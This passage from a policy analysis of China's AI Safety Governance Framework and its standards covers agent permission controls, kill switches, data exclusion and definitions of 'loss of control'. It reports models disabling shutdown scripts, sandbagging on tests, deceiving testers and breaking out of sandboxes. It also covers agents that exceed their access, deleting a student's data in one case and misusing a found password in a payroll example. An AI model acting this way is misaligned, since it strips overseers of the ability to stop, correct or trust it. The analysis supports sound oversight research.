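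For personal data, version 1.0 mostly applies existing privacy law to every stage of an AI system, from collection to deletion. A company can strip names and numbers from its training data, block them in the model's answers or use differential privacy. Version 3.0 describes the harder problem of personal information that remains in a model's parameters. If a woman asks a company to delete her phone number, an engineer can remove it from a database in seconds, but the model has no single entry to delete. Retraining the model without her data would work, but it would take about as much computation as the original training. Researchers are therefore developing "machine unlearning", which aims to get the same result by adjusting the model's weights. They still struggle to show that the information is gone and not just harder to extract.

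### Measures that need new science

Nobody can fully trace why a deep-learning system gives a wrong answer, so errors are hard to fix and blame is hard to assign. In version 1.0, TC260 asks developers for clear explanations that accurately reflect how a system reached its result. This is a very high standard, because current methods explain some behaviour of large models well but leave much of it unexplained. Researchers can measure which parts of an input influenced an output, or look inside the network for a pattern that corresponds to an idea such as "this code is insecure". They can then alter the pattern and see whether the output changes as predicted.

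Interpretability is the only technical direction with its own research paragraph in version 1.0. The paragraph calls for work on transparency, trustworthiness and error correction, using machine-learning theory, training methods and human-computer interaction, but includes no measure of success. Nearly two years later, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, was still asking for more research investment in interpretability, privacy and robustness, according to Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026).

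Businesses have started to ask for explanations too. 经济参考报's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026) quotes Xie Yunpeng, an executive at Yunji, which supplies robots to hotels, as saying that its customers used to worry mainly about data leaks but now also want to know why the AI made a decision and whether they can trace a fault. Customers can already trace faults with a good log of sensor readings and commands, but they can't use it to find out why the model chose one action over another.

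On robustness, version 1.0 calls for developers to test how well a product withstands outside interference and to inform users of its limits. It lists no attacks to test against, so a developer could choose easy ones. Version 2.0 adds adversarial training, in which engineers search for inputs that make a model fail, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it, train the model to respond correctly to them, and then search again. The method works best against attacks similar to those in the training set, but a chatbot's users can vary their wording, language and file types almost without limit. In its January 2026 report, CAICT described defences for AI as still exploratory and AI systems as harder to test than ordinary networks or data.

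Version 1.0 addresses alignment in a guideline about bias, which asks for algorithms that keep "value and ethical risks" controllable. The context suggests that these risks are mainly offensive or politically unwelcome answers. Version 3.0 goes further, warning that insufficient alignment can leave a model unable to internalise safety rules, and that models may deceive testers or hide their abilities.

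Better scores on existing tests cannot solve this problem, because a model that has adopted a rule and a model that follows it only when it detects a test can both give perfect answers during training. To tell them apart, researchers would need to find the difference in the network's internal activity or create tests that the model mistakes for real situations. A project that only made a model refuse harmful requests more often would fit the wording of version 1.0 but do little about the problem in version 3.0.

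Version 3.0 also criticises closed models' safeguards for judging context poorly and not letting users adjust them. CAICT's tests of coding models raised the same problem of telling a legitimate user from an attacker. Researchers can make steady progress on this problem by collecting realistic pairs of requests and measuring how often models refuse legitimate users and how often they help dangerous ones.

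### Emergency shutdown

Version 1.0 asks for efficient emergency controls only for AI in government, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety and health. It also asks that users in these sectors be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. Geopolitechs lists "kill switches" among the technical measures of version 2.0.

A kill switch usually needs a person to press it, while a "circuit breaker" acts automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, for example when an agent sends 1,000 requests in a minute. Companies can build both today for systems that run on their own servers, as long as the control is outside the AI system's reach. Version 3.0 cites reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script and carried on with their task. Even if an agent can edit a script in its own workspace, it cannot easily restore access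 that the server has cancelled.

It is often harder to stop an agent safely than just to stop it. If an agent in a power company is halfway through moving electricity from one line to another, an abrupt stop could cause the blackout that the transfer was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore have to work out a safe stopping state for each task and practise switching to manual control. Version 1.0 does not specify how quickly an agent should shut down, who may order a shutdown or how often a company should test the process.

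*正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, recommends switching off single abilities instead of whole systems. For example, the operator would freeze payments if they go wrong, or cancel a credential if someone steals it. This is sensible for ordinary faults, but an operator who cannot tell what an agent is doing will still need to stop the whole system. Neither approach works on an open-weight model once other people have copied it to their own machines.

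### Can data exclusion keep weapons knowledge out of a model?

Versions 1.0 and 2.0 ask developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, to stop AI from helping amateurs make them. This pairing of a risk with a measure is one of the easiest to test, because TC260 states both fairly clearly.

A developer could carry out the measure in five steps:

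1. Specialists decide which material is dangerous.
2. Engineers use examples of it to train a classifier, a program that sorts documents into "dangerous" and "harmless".
3. The classifier checks the whole training set, and specialists review doubtful cases.
4. The developer removes the dangerous documents and trains the model on the rest.
5. Testers check whether the finished model lacks the knowledge.

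Because dangerous documents are rare, even a very good classifier would flag far more harmless documents than dangerous ones. If a training set had one billion documents and 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier that caught 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 9,900 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 harmless documents for every dangerous one. Losing 1% of the data might be acceptable if the errors were spread evenly, but most of them would probably fall on chemistry, medicine and nuclear energy. Human reviewers could not check that many documents, so the developer would have to choose between a weaker filter and a model that is worse at science.

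The 100 missed documents may not matter much if a model needs to see a fact many times to learn it reliably, but they could matter a lot if one of them contains a rare and complete method.

A more basic difficulty is that much of the relevant knowledge has peaceful uses. The equations that guide a missile also guide a satellite launcher, and research on how viruses spread helps with vaccines. A capable model could combine material from harmless textbooks into dangerous advice even if its training data included no weapons manuals. Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 as acknowledging that AI training inevitably takes in such dual-use knowledge. If they are right, TC260 asks developers to "ensure" an exclusion that the same framework treats as impossible to complete.

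Retrieval, which version 2.0 warns about, is another way around the filter. To close this gap, a provider would have to both control what the model can search and check its answers. A provider can do this on a hosted service, but a user who runs an open-weight model can connect it to any collection of documents.

Data exclusion still has one important advantage over teaching a model to refuse. If a user removes the model's refusals, there is much less of the excluded knowledge to recover than in an ordinary model. The user could train the missing knowledge back in, but would first have to find the material and understand enough to choose it well, which an amateur would find difficult. The measure therefore makes most sense for open-weight models, although TC260 does not single them out in version 1.0.

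A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still know a great deal about them, so refusals are a poor test of the filter. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the filter and one without, remove the refusals from both, and compare how well each does on proxy tasks that require similar knowledge but are safe to publish. Researchers should then repeat the comparison with search switched on. If search closes the gap, the filter protects only against people who cannot find the documents themselves.

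Version 1.0 is precise about the fields, but it does not define "sensitive data", specify how much a filter may miss or name anyone to check the filtering. Terrorists could use a public list of documents to remove as a reading list, so the government would need to share it with developers in confidence. Companies that already screen for banned political content have some of the software they need, but they probably employ too few virologists for this work.

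Data exclusion could therefore delay or discourage a poorly trained attacker with modest downsides, but it cannot by itself keep users of a capable model from getting weapons knowledge. Under Version 1.0, providers should also not offer services beyond a preset scope, and should get better at tracing the end use of AI systems. Tracing could help when a provider knows its customers, but it is of little use when people download models anonymously.

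### Flaws passed on by open-weight models

A flaw in one popular open-weight model can reappear in hundreds of products built on it. Version 1.0 identified this risk but included no specific technical measure for it. The closest provision is a guideline that service providers review developers' statements of responsibility, so that responsibility can be traced back to every model in a product. This may help a court decide who is liable for an accident, but it does not detect flaws in the models.

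An assessment would have to compare a "parent" model with the "child" models built from it. For example, testers could run the same attacks on an original model and on a bank's customised version, before and after each change. If both fail in the same way, the bank's version has probably inherited the flaw. If only the bank's version fails, the bank's own training may have weakened a safeguard that worked before. Testers also need a reliable record of which model each one was built from, because a small developer may build on a copy of a copy and not know what the previous owner changed.

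Companies can run these comparisons now, but they can't yet predict the results. A useful research question is which safeguards survive ordinary fine-tuning, and why. An answer would let the original developer fix weaknesses before thousands of people download the model, while a fix can still reach everyone who will use it.

According to the television interview in 华侨网, version 3.0 strengthens the security of open-source models and the supply chain and sets out prohibited acts for people who download and use open models. Clear prohibitions could help a company write its internal rules, but they do less about unnoticed flaws. A framework without legal force also will not stop someone who downloads a model to remove its safeguards.

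### Controls for agents in version 3.0

With agents, the work shifts from checking a model's output to limiting its actions. According to 虎嗅网, the agent risks in version 3.0 cover design, deployment, instructions, planning, tool use, memory, output and retirement. Retirement poses a risk because an agent no longer in use may still have a working password.

The commentary also gives its own example of how permission controls can work, in which a user asks an agent to book a flight to Shanghai for no more than 5,000 yuan. Software turns the request into a set of rules that a computer can check. The rules identify the user and the agent, allow payment, forbid signing contracts, limit how often one agent may pass the task to another, and expire on Friday. Whenever the agent tries to act, a separate program compares the action with these rules and can allow it, refuse it, delay it, run it in a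 sandbox or ask a person. An operator could, for instance, require a person to approve any payment above 50,000 yuan, or delay the deletion of more than 100 files by five minutes while an administrator reviews it.

When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's permissions should never exceed the first's, a rule 虎嗅网 writes as Authority(child) ⊆ Authority(parent). The rule is necessary, but it doesn't limit what several agents can do together. If the travel agent passes its 5,000-yuan limit to one agent for flights and another for hotels, each stays within the parent's authority, but together they could spend 10,000. The system therefore also needs a shared record of the remaining budget.

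Much of this technology already exists. Alibaba Cloud sells a gateway that checks each request an agent makes to outside tools against a company's rules. In September 2026 the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet domain names, launched a platform that gives agents verifiable identities. The platform does not decide what an agent may do, so a bank still has to check whether a correctly identified agent has permission to move money. According to 经济参考报, Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI research institute, expects identity checks, permission control, behaviour audits, anomaly monitoring and real-time response to become important supports for agents.

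Version 3.0 warns that attackers can hijack or poison the tools an agent uses, or tamper with the results those tools return. An operator can restrict an agent to approved tools, limit how often it calls them, and have it treat every result as information rather than instructions. The last measure is hard to guarantee because a language model processes data and instructions as the same kind of text.

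Memory needs similar protection. Version 3.0 lists four problems: keeping the wrong information, distortion over time, contamination and theft. A simple defence is to store each memory with its source, date and level of trust. An agent could then use a note from a website to compare hotel prices, but not to change the account it pays from. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) likewise finds that the design of memory, tool authorisation and delegation strongly affects whether an agent's weaknesses are contained or amplified.

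Planning is the hardest part. Version 3.0 warns that an agent may misunderstand what a user wants, drift from the task or take on an attacker's goal. Li Xinling (李新玲, 2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, reports a case from Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University. A student told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and deleted all the data there. The agent could reach the student's files, so it was not properly isolated from them, though Li's article presents the case as evidence that agents can break through isolation. The limit seems to have existed mainly in the instruction. Wei Tao, Ant Group's chief technology security officer, says in the same article that agents work mostly in natural language, which is too ambiguous to set exact limits.

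Permission checks help because they do not depend on the agent's understanding, but they usually cover one action at a time. An office agent may have permission to read a customer list, write a summary and email a business partner. If it does all three, it may leak the customer list without breaking any rule. To prevent this, a monitor has to detect the purpose of a sequence of steps, preferably before the last one. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to do that for long tasks without blocking a lot of legitimate work.

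A speaker at the conference Li covered proposed that agents should not set their own ultimate goals, approve their own upgrades, expand their own resources or increase their own permissions. Companies can largely enforce the last three with release procedures, quotas and access controls. To enforce the first, they would need to know an agent's goals, which they cannot determine from logs or permission systems.

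## What "loss of control" means in the official texts

The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), can describe a skidding car as well as a machine that escapes human control, and official texts on AI use it almost as loosely. The law scholar Li Qiang, writing in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) for CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. TC260 has warned since 2024 that AI might escape human control, but its texts also apply the term to faults in ordinary products and to terrorists' access to weapons knowledge. Foreign analysts think the term also reflects a political worry that the Party could lose control of information.

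### From a future scenario to reported incidents

| Version | What gets out of control | How it happens | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from people | Fast technical progress | In the future |
| 2.0 (2025) | The same | A sudden "leap" in intelligence comes first | In the future |
| 3.0 (2026) | Models that refuse to shut down, hide abilities from testers or break into real systems | Models break rules to reach a goal | Already, according to industry reports |
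| 3.0, preface | The speed and direction of AI development | AI improves itself faster and faster | Early signs now |

The English text of version 1.0 describes AI as "attempting to seize control from humans", while translations of version 2.0 describe it as competing with people for control. This is probably only a difference in translation, because Reuters also uses "competing" for version 1.0 in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

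The "leap" in version 2.0 was a real change, and it makes safety testing harder. If dangerous abilities appear suddenly, researchers can infer little about next year's model from a reassuring test of this year's. Version 2.0 calls on developers to test regularly whether a model could pose a risk of loss of control, but the passages Tsinghua CISS quotes do not describe such a test.

TC260 also added "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" to the four governing principles of version 1.0. A new appendix called for a system of human control at critical stages, with people making the final decision. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the update a "major leap" in governance logic (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). That somewhat overstates the change, since the loss-of-control scenario was already a year old. But the risk had gone from the last item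 on a list to one of the framework's stated concerns throughout.

In version 3.0, TC260 cites evidence where it had earlier speculated. Under the heading "behaviour departs from expectations", it warns that models may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive testers and refuse users' instructions. A box gives three examples from industry reports: models that disabled a shutdown script, models that did worse on purpose once they recognised a test, and models that broke into real systems to improve their scores.

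TC260 does not name any models or studies. The last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem also affects Chinese models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

According to the same box, such behaviour challenges people's ability to control a system's operation, interrupt it and rely on safety tests. This is the framework's most useful passage on the subject, because researchers can turn each part into an experiment. They can change an agent's instructions halfway through a task, or order it to stop, and see whether it complies. To study whether safety tests are reliable, they again need tests that a model mistakes for real situations.

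The preface to version 3.0 describes a different danger. If AI does more of the work of improving AI, people may be unable to check the changes as fast as the systems make them. This could happen without any single system resisting human control. Useful metrics would include how much AI speeds up research and what share of the changes a person still reviews, but the preface calls only for "attention and vigilance". Elsewhere, the framework's principles call for research on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks.

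The principle on loss of control has also changed. In version 2.0, it referred to runaway risks that threaten human survival. In version 3.0, its main example is agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and human survival appears under another principle. TC260 probably made agents the main example because it now had incidents to point to, rather than because it was retreating from the more extreme scenario.

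### Four things people can lose control of

| Meaning | Who loses control of what | Where it appears | Research that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human direction | People lose control of an AI system | All three versions of the framework | Tests for deception and resistance to shutdown; containment |
| A product or agent fails in operation | An operator loses control of a product | Version 1.0; the May 2026 guidelines on agents | Reliability, permissions, monitoring, recovery |
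| Weapons knowledge spreads | The state loses control of dangerous knowledge | Version 2.0 | Data exclusion; tests of biological and chemical abilities |
| The Party loses command of information | The Party loses control of public debate | Passages on ideological security, usually without the word *shikong* | Content filters; detection of bots and deepfakes |

In its most ordinary sense, loss of control means product failure. Version 1.0 lists it with interruptions and poor performance as a result of improper use of AI, or outside attacks on it, in finance, energy or transport. A self-driving car with faulty braking software is out of control in this sense, although it has no aims of its own. Version 3.0 also uses *shikong* for the faulty warehouse robot that disrupts the others.

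Version 2.0 applies *shikong* (loss of control) to weapons knowledge, as when a terrorist learns from a model how to make a nerve agent. The state loses control of the knowledge, though the AI system may be doing exactly what its user wants. In Li's glossary, the measures for building consensus on loss of control, drawn from version 2.0, begin with limits on AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work. Anyone counting references to "loss of control" as evidence of concern about runaway AI will therefore include many about human misuse.

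The political meaning of "loss of control" is partly an interpretation. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that social media bots could gain the power to set the agenda online and shape public values, but it listed this under "cognitive risks", separately from AI that seizes control. Sheehan and Singer connect the two by describing a fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". They are right that a system nobody controls is also outside the Party's control, but a chatbot that gives a forbidden political answer can escape the Party's control while still following its user's instructions.

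### Testing the definitions on hard cases

Li proposes that an AI system is out of control if it does not operate in line with the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Either condition is enough, which makes the definition very broad. A safety framework hosted by METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This covers roughly the second of Li's conditions only.

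| Case | Li's definition | Definition in the framework hosted by METR |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a court case, and the user closes the window | Yes, because it missed the intended goal | No |
| An agent exceeds its permissions to finish a task, but stops when told | Yes, if the goal includes limits on how to reach it | Unclear: people could stop it but had not directed it reliably |
| An agent disables its shutdown script and works on until someone cuts off its server | Yes | Partly: one way of stopping it failed and another worked |
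| A criminal downloads a model and uses it for a cyberattack | Depends on whose goals count | Yes for the developer, no for the criminal |
| A chatbot accurately answers a banned political question | Depends on whose goals count | No |

Companies are most likely to encounter loss of control when an agent exceeds its permissions. Suppose a company asks an agent to correct a payroll error. The agent has no access to the payroll database, so it finds an administrator's password in an old file, corrects the error and reports success. Most managers would say they had lost control of the agent, even though it did the task and never resisted anyone, because the limits on access were part of what they wanted.

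Version 3.0 covers this case alongside others in which models break rules to complete a task. The entry focuses on what the agent did, as an incident report reasonably would, but it does not establish how much control the company still had.

A scale would handle such cases better than a yes-or-no definition. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, distinguishes between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. On a natural reading of those terms, the payroll agent is a case of deviation. If it copied itself to other machines and administrators needed a week to remove it, that would be a bounded loss. If nobody could regain control, it would be a strict loss. TC260's grading factors (application, intelligence and scale) describe where a system works and what it can do, but not how much control people have lost or whether they can regain it.

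Li's glossary also quotes a narrower definition from a 2025 Chinese white paper on agents. In it, "behavioural loss of control" means that an agent leaves its planned course, for example because its goals were badly specified, with unpredictable *physical* consequences. This definition fits a factory robot that leaves its route, but it is too narrow for much of what agents do. It is a poor fit for the payroll agent or for an agent that deletes a bank's records.

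A more original suggestion in the glossary is to borrow two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the acts in question. By analogy, the company had overall control of its payroll agent but not effective control over the use of the password. The distinction could help a court assign liability, but it is less useful to safety engineers because neither test depends on whether the company could have stopped the agent in time.

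### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

In May 2026, CAC issued joint guidelines specifically on AI agents. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy*, translates their title as implementation opinions on the "Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents". As the title suggests, the guidelines both promote agents and set limits on them.

The guidelines list "operational loss of control" (运行失控) as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulation of algorithms and system vulnerabilities. The other risks on the list suggest that the drafters were thinking more of faults and attacks than of an AI system seeking power. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards. The Straits Times describes these as requirements, although Chinese "implementation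 opinions" usually set policy without penalties of their own.

These four abilities give researchers a fairly clear sequence of problems:

- **Discovery.** A monitor has to recognise that the payroll agent's login was improper, although the password was correct.
- **Intervention.** Someone has to be able to change the agent's course while it is working.
- **Blocking.** The system has to refuse the improper action before it takes effect.
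- **Recovery.** The company has to restore its data. This is easy for an edited file with a backup, but nobody can make a business partner forget an email.

The guidelines also leave the final decision over an agent's autonomous actions to the user. This is a good principle, but it is easy to satisfy formally without giving the user real control. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day would leave its user less than three seconds for each, and the user would approve everything or turn off approval requests. For the principle to work, researchers have to find out which decisions need a person's review and how to present them so that the person notices a bad one.

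### Xi Jinping's call for human control

Xi Jinping brought the subject to the highest political level in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI must always remain under human control and, as Xinhua quotes the speech, that measures to prevent loss of control must improve in good time. He also called for AI to become a "trusted tool" of humanity. The phrase implies that people can control AI, which fits the view that CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) attributes to most Chinese policymakers, that AI is powerful but governable.

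Human control was only part of Xi's point. In a summary by China's State Council (2026), the same passage urges countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The speech evidently also had a diplomatic purpose, which was to criticise American restrictions on technology exports. This does not make the concern about control insincere, because a government can worry about losing control of AI and also want to buy foreign chips.

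Shared wording suggests that TC260 and the leadership borrow from each other. Ten months before Xi's speech, version 2.0 had already said that AI must always be under human control. Xi also spoke of "inherent" and "derivative" risks, two of the framework's classes. He renewed the April 2025 call for laws, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and eight weeks later version 3.0 repeated the new wording almost exactly.

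The preface to version 3.0 also promises to look for answers to four "questions of the times" from Xi's speech. In the official English version, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), the questions are how to get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how to meet ethical challenges and how to make AI available to all. None of them is directly about what people should do if a machine refuses an order. Xi's support makes it politically safer for Chinese officials and scientists to raise that problem, but leaves them to define it.

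### Chen Yixin's list of threats

State Security Minister Chen Yixin presented a different set of worries on 13 September 2026, one day before the release of version 3.0. Chen's essay appeared in a magazine that CAC publishes. The Chinese text of Chen's list, on the financial news site JRJ, has six risks:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
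2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect data, and Chinese users leak data through foreign AI products.
4. Some countries use their lead in AI to restrict others' access to technology.
5. Opaque algorithms, bias and unclear liability strain the government of society, and the law cannot keep up.
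6. AI changes warfare by helping armies to find targets and make decisions.

These cases do not include an AI system that escapes human control. The closest one involves open-source agents such as the popular "Lobster". An outsider could remotely take over such an agent's permissions on a device, in which case a person would still be in control, though not an authorized one.

The omission mostly reflects the role of Chen's ministry, which is to catch spies and protect the political system, so it naturally looks for a hostile human behind each danger. Still, the essay shows that not every senior security official routinely lists loss of control to AI as a danger yet, even after Xi's speech. The essay opens with another kind of control, quoting Xi on firmly keeping "the initiative" in AI's development and governance (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

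Chen's proposals are broader than the list of risks. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), they include a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, stricter security reviews, and more research on AI trends, chips and software. Such a platform could help catch a runaway agent, but only if its designers planned for one. Analysts look for disinformation campaigns in what people and bots post, but they need records of logins, network traffic and computing power use to find an agent that has copied itself to another company's server.

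### Whose control?

The term "human control" does not specify which humans are in charge. CAC guides the framework and also enforces political censorship, so a critic can argue that "preventing loss of control" means making AI more obedient to the Party. In that case, successful research would give the state a more reliable tool for surveillance and propaganda. The official texts give this objection some support. Version 1.0 includes ideological security among its AI risks, and Chen puts political security first. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech likewise notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean very different things, including political control.

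The Party cannot use AI to stay in power if the AI does not take orders, so its interest in its own survival makes its concern about runaway AI more believable. An agent that disables its shutdown script is as much a problem for a censor as for a hospital. Much of the necessary research also doesn't depend on who is in charge. If a Chinese laboratory found a reliable way to detect when a model hides its abilities, a laboratory in London could use the method too.

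This reply is convincing for interruption, containment and the detection of deception. It is much weaker for value alignment, because someone has to choose the values, and it doesn't address the risk that a government will give an obedient system a bad order. One way to sort the research is by whether it would still be useful without China's rules on political content. A test for resistance to shutdown would be just as useful, but a test of whether a chatbot avoids banned subjects would have no purpose.

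The May guidelines have the same problem. They let the user make the final decision about an agent's actions, such as which flight to book. But the provider still has to block banned political content, such as a leaflet criticising the Party, even if the user asks for it.

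## How framework priorities become technical standards

The AI Safety Governance Framework affects companies most directly when a standard turns one of its priorities into a requirement that testers can check. TC260 usually develops these standards through a plan, a draft and a round of public comments. It has made the most progress on labelling AI content and filtering harmful text, partly because it started work on both before it published the framework. It is now moving quickly on standards for agents, but has so far produced little more than plans for standards on weapons and loss of control.

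### The draft standards system of January 2025

TC260 published its draft AI Safety Standards System four months after version 1.0 and took comments from 26 January to 21 February 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* counts 16 documents that TC260 had published by then: 12 recommended national standards, three practice guides and one technical document. Another eight were in development, one of them mandatory. The total of 24 matches Concordia AI's count of "current and future standards" in the draft. If the two counts cover the same documents, two-thirds of the system existed before TC260 drew up the draft.

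The newer ideas are probably in addition to the 24. Concordia AI found plans for standards on loss of control, alignment, testing benchmarks, agents and safety guardrails. The most specific plan was for an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide" to address loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone was working on it.

MIIT has a parallel programme, run by the AI standards committee it set up in December 2024. In March 2025 the committee published a draft guide with plans to finish its standards within two to three years. The guide includes interpretability, which is also a goal of the framework. Industry groups can start standards too. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV News that they can bring users and security firms together to write group standards, and even industry and national ones.

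### Labels, emergencies and risk grades

Labelling went from framework to binding rule in under a year. Version 1.0 proposed visible and hidden labels in September 2024, and the mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Sheehan and Singer use labelling to show how quickly TC260 can put its framework into practice. However, TC260 had already issued a practice guide on labelling AI content in 2023, which makes the example a little weaker. The framework therefore did not start the work on labelling, though it may have helped.

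On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 issued a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies. As Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it, the guide covers three kinds of incident:

- **Content.** A model produces illegal or harmful material, which includes sharing techniques for hacking or data theft.
- **Data.** Someone leaks, alters or poisons data.
- **Cyberattacks.** Someone tampers with a model or overloads the service.

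Under the guide, companies should grade each incident from level 4 (general) to level 1 (especially major), based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. For example, a mass leak of sensitive personal data is level 2, and large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is level 1. Companies should also monitor their models in real time, hold drills, contain the damage (for instance, by suspending the service or retraining the model) and report significant incidents to regulators.

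The guide mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and loss of control not at all. Its grading method also works poorly for such cases. If an agent copied itself to another company's server and an engineer deleted the copy an hour later, the incident would get a low grade because the business loss would be close to zero and the public would never notice. Regulators should still hear about such incidents because they are warnings, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near misses.

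Work on a standard for grading risks in advance began with a call for drafters, issued three days after the emergency guide. Six months later, a draft was ready for comment, which SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists as a "Classification and Grading Method for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications". This is the clearest case of a line in the framework leading to a new standard. Companies may end up using two scales, because version 2.0 has five levels for potential risks and the emergency guide has four levels for incidents that have already happened.

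### The AI safety working group

Until 2026, TC260 handled most AI work in a group on emerging technologies that also covered subjects such as quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 it announced a separate working group for AI, WG9. The group surveys existing standards, proposes an overall system of standards and writes new ones. Any company, university or research institute registered in China can apply to join if it works on AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership*.

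Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists four vice-chairs under Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory: Zhang Zhen of CNCERT-CC, Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of the police ministry's Third Research Institute and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Zhou's laboratory studies frontier risks, but three of the four vice-chairs come from bodies that work mainly on network security or policing. Concordia AI, which also works on frontier risks, has since joined the group.

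At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. Four days later TC260 published six priorities for the year:

1. Grading the security of AI applications
2. Assessing how mature a company's AI security is
3. Human-like chatbots
4. Agents
5. Safety guardrails
6. Data security and personal information

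None of the six explicitly mentions a frontier risk. "Guardrails" comes closest if it still refers to the 2025 guide on loss of control, but the term could equally mean software that blocks banned content.

Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that over 350 people from more than 200 organisations attended the group's second meeting, on 12–13 May in Shanghai, which covered 16 proposed national standards. Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reports that a third meeting, on 18 July, covered key national standards and security rules for AI in several industries, and that standards in six areas were about to be released for public comment.

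TC260's data security group, WG8, is also writing AI standards. One proposal, on protecting AI users' personal information, would require providers to ensure that deleted data no longer appears in a model's outputs. Testers can check this more easily than whether the model still stores the data. But a provider could probably pass by blocking a phone number in the model's answers while leaving it in the weights, so the rule would support research on machine unlearning less than it first seems to.

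### From a report on agents to a mandatory standard

On the day of WG9's first meeting, TC260's secretariat released a 90-page report on agents. The report identifies 11 threats and proposes measures against each. The threats Concordia AI mentions include data leaks, misused tools, and failures that cascade from one system to the next.

The report's division into perception, planning, memory and action helps testers because one attack can pass through every stage. For example, a shop's agent might read a fake notice saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, plan a payment, store the new account number in memory and send the money. A tester who checks each stage, and not just the payment, can find out whether the agent should have doubted the notice, refused to store the number or asked a person before paying.

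The report goes beyond ordinary security by calling for limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system. Concordia AI takes this as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. The report also proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first is a basic security framework for agents, and the others cover testing, connections between agents, collaboration among agents, and the grading of agent applications.

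The report came out almost six months before version 3.0 of the framework, which divides agent risks in much the same way. Standards work can therefore influence frameworks as well as follow them, because people who write standards learn which risks they can describe and test, and the next framework incorporates what they learn.

The standard with the most legal force concerns agents that the public uses. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the state standards administration approved a project for a mandatory standard on their basic security. CAC is in charge, and China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT-CC lead the drafting. The standard is meant to turn broad red lines into requirements that testers can check and regulators can use to decide who may enter the market.

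According to SESEC, the subjects of the proposal that China Mobile presented in the spring include an agent's identity and permissions, its use of tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, logs, the blocking of abnormal behaviour and emergency shutdown. Drafters will have to settle points that version 1.0 left open, such as how many seconds an agent may keep running after a stop order. Some participants objected that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent", that the technology is immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation. The first objection is the most serious for a tester, because a company could avoid the standard by arguing that its product is only a chatbot with a few tools.

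WG9's other mandatory project, on human-like chatbots, follows a CAC regulation that took effect in July 2026. The group's leaders expect approval of the standard in April 2027, so companies will have to comply with the regulation for about nine months before they can see the final tests.

### Inside the generative AI standard

GB/T 45654-2025 is the best example of a finished test. Companies use this recommended standard for generative AI services when they file a product with CAC. CSET translated the full text as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax were among the many organisations that drafted the standard. It grew out of a February 2024 technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), and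 took effect on 1 November 2025.

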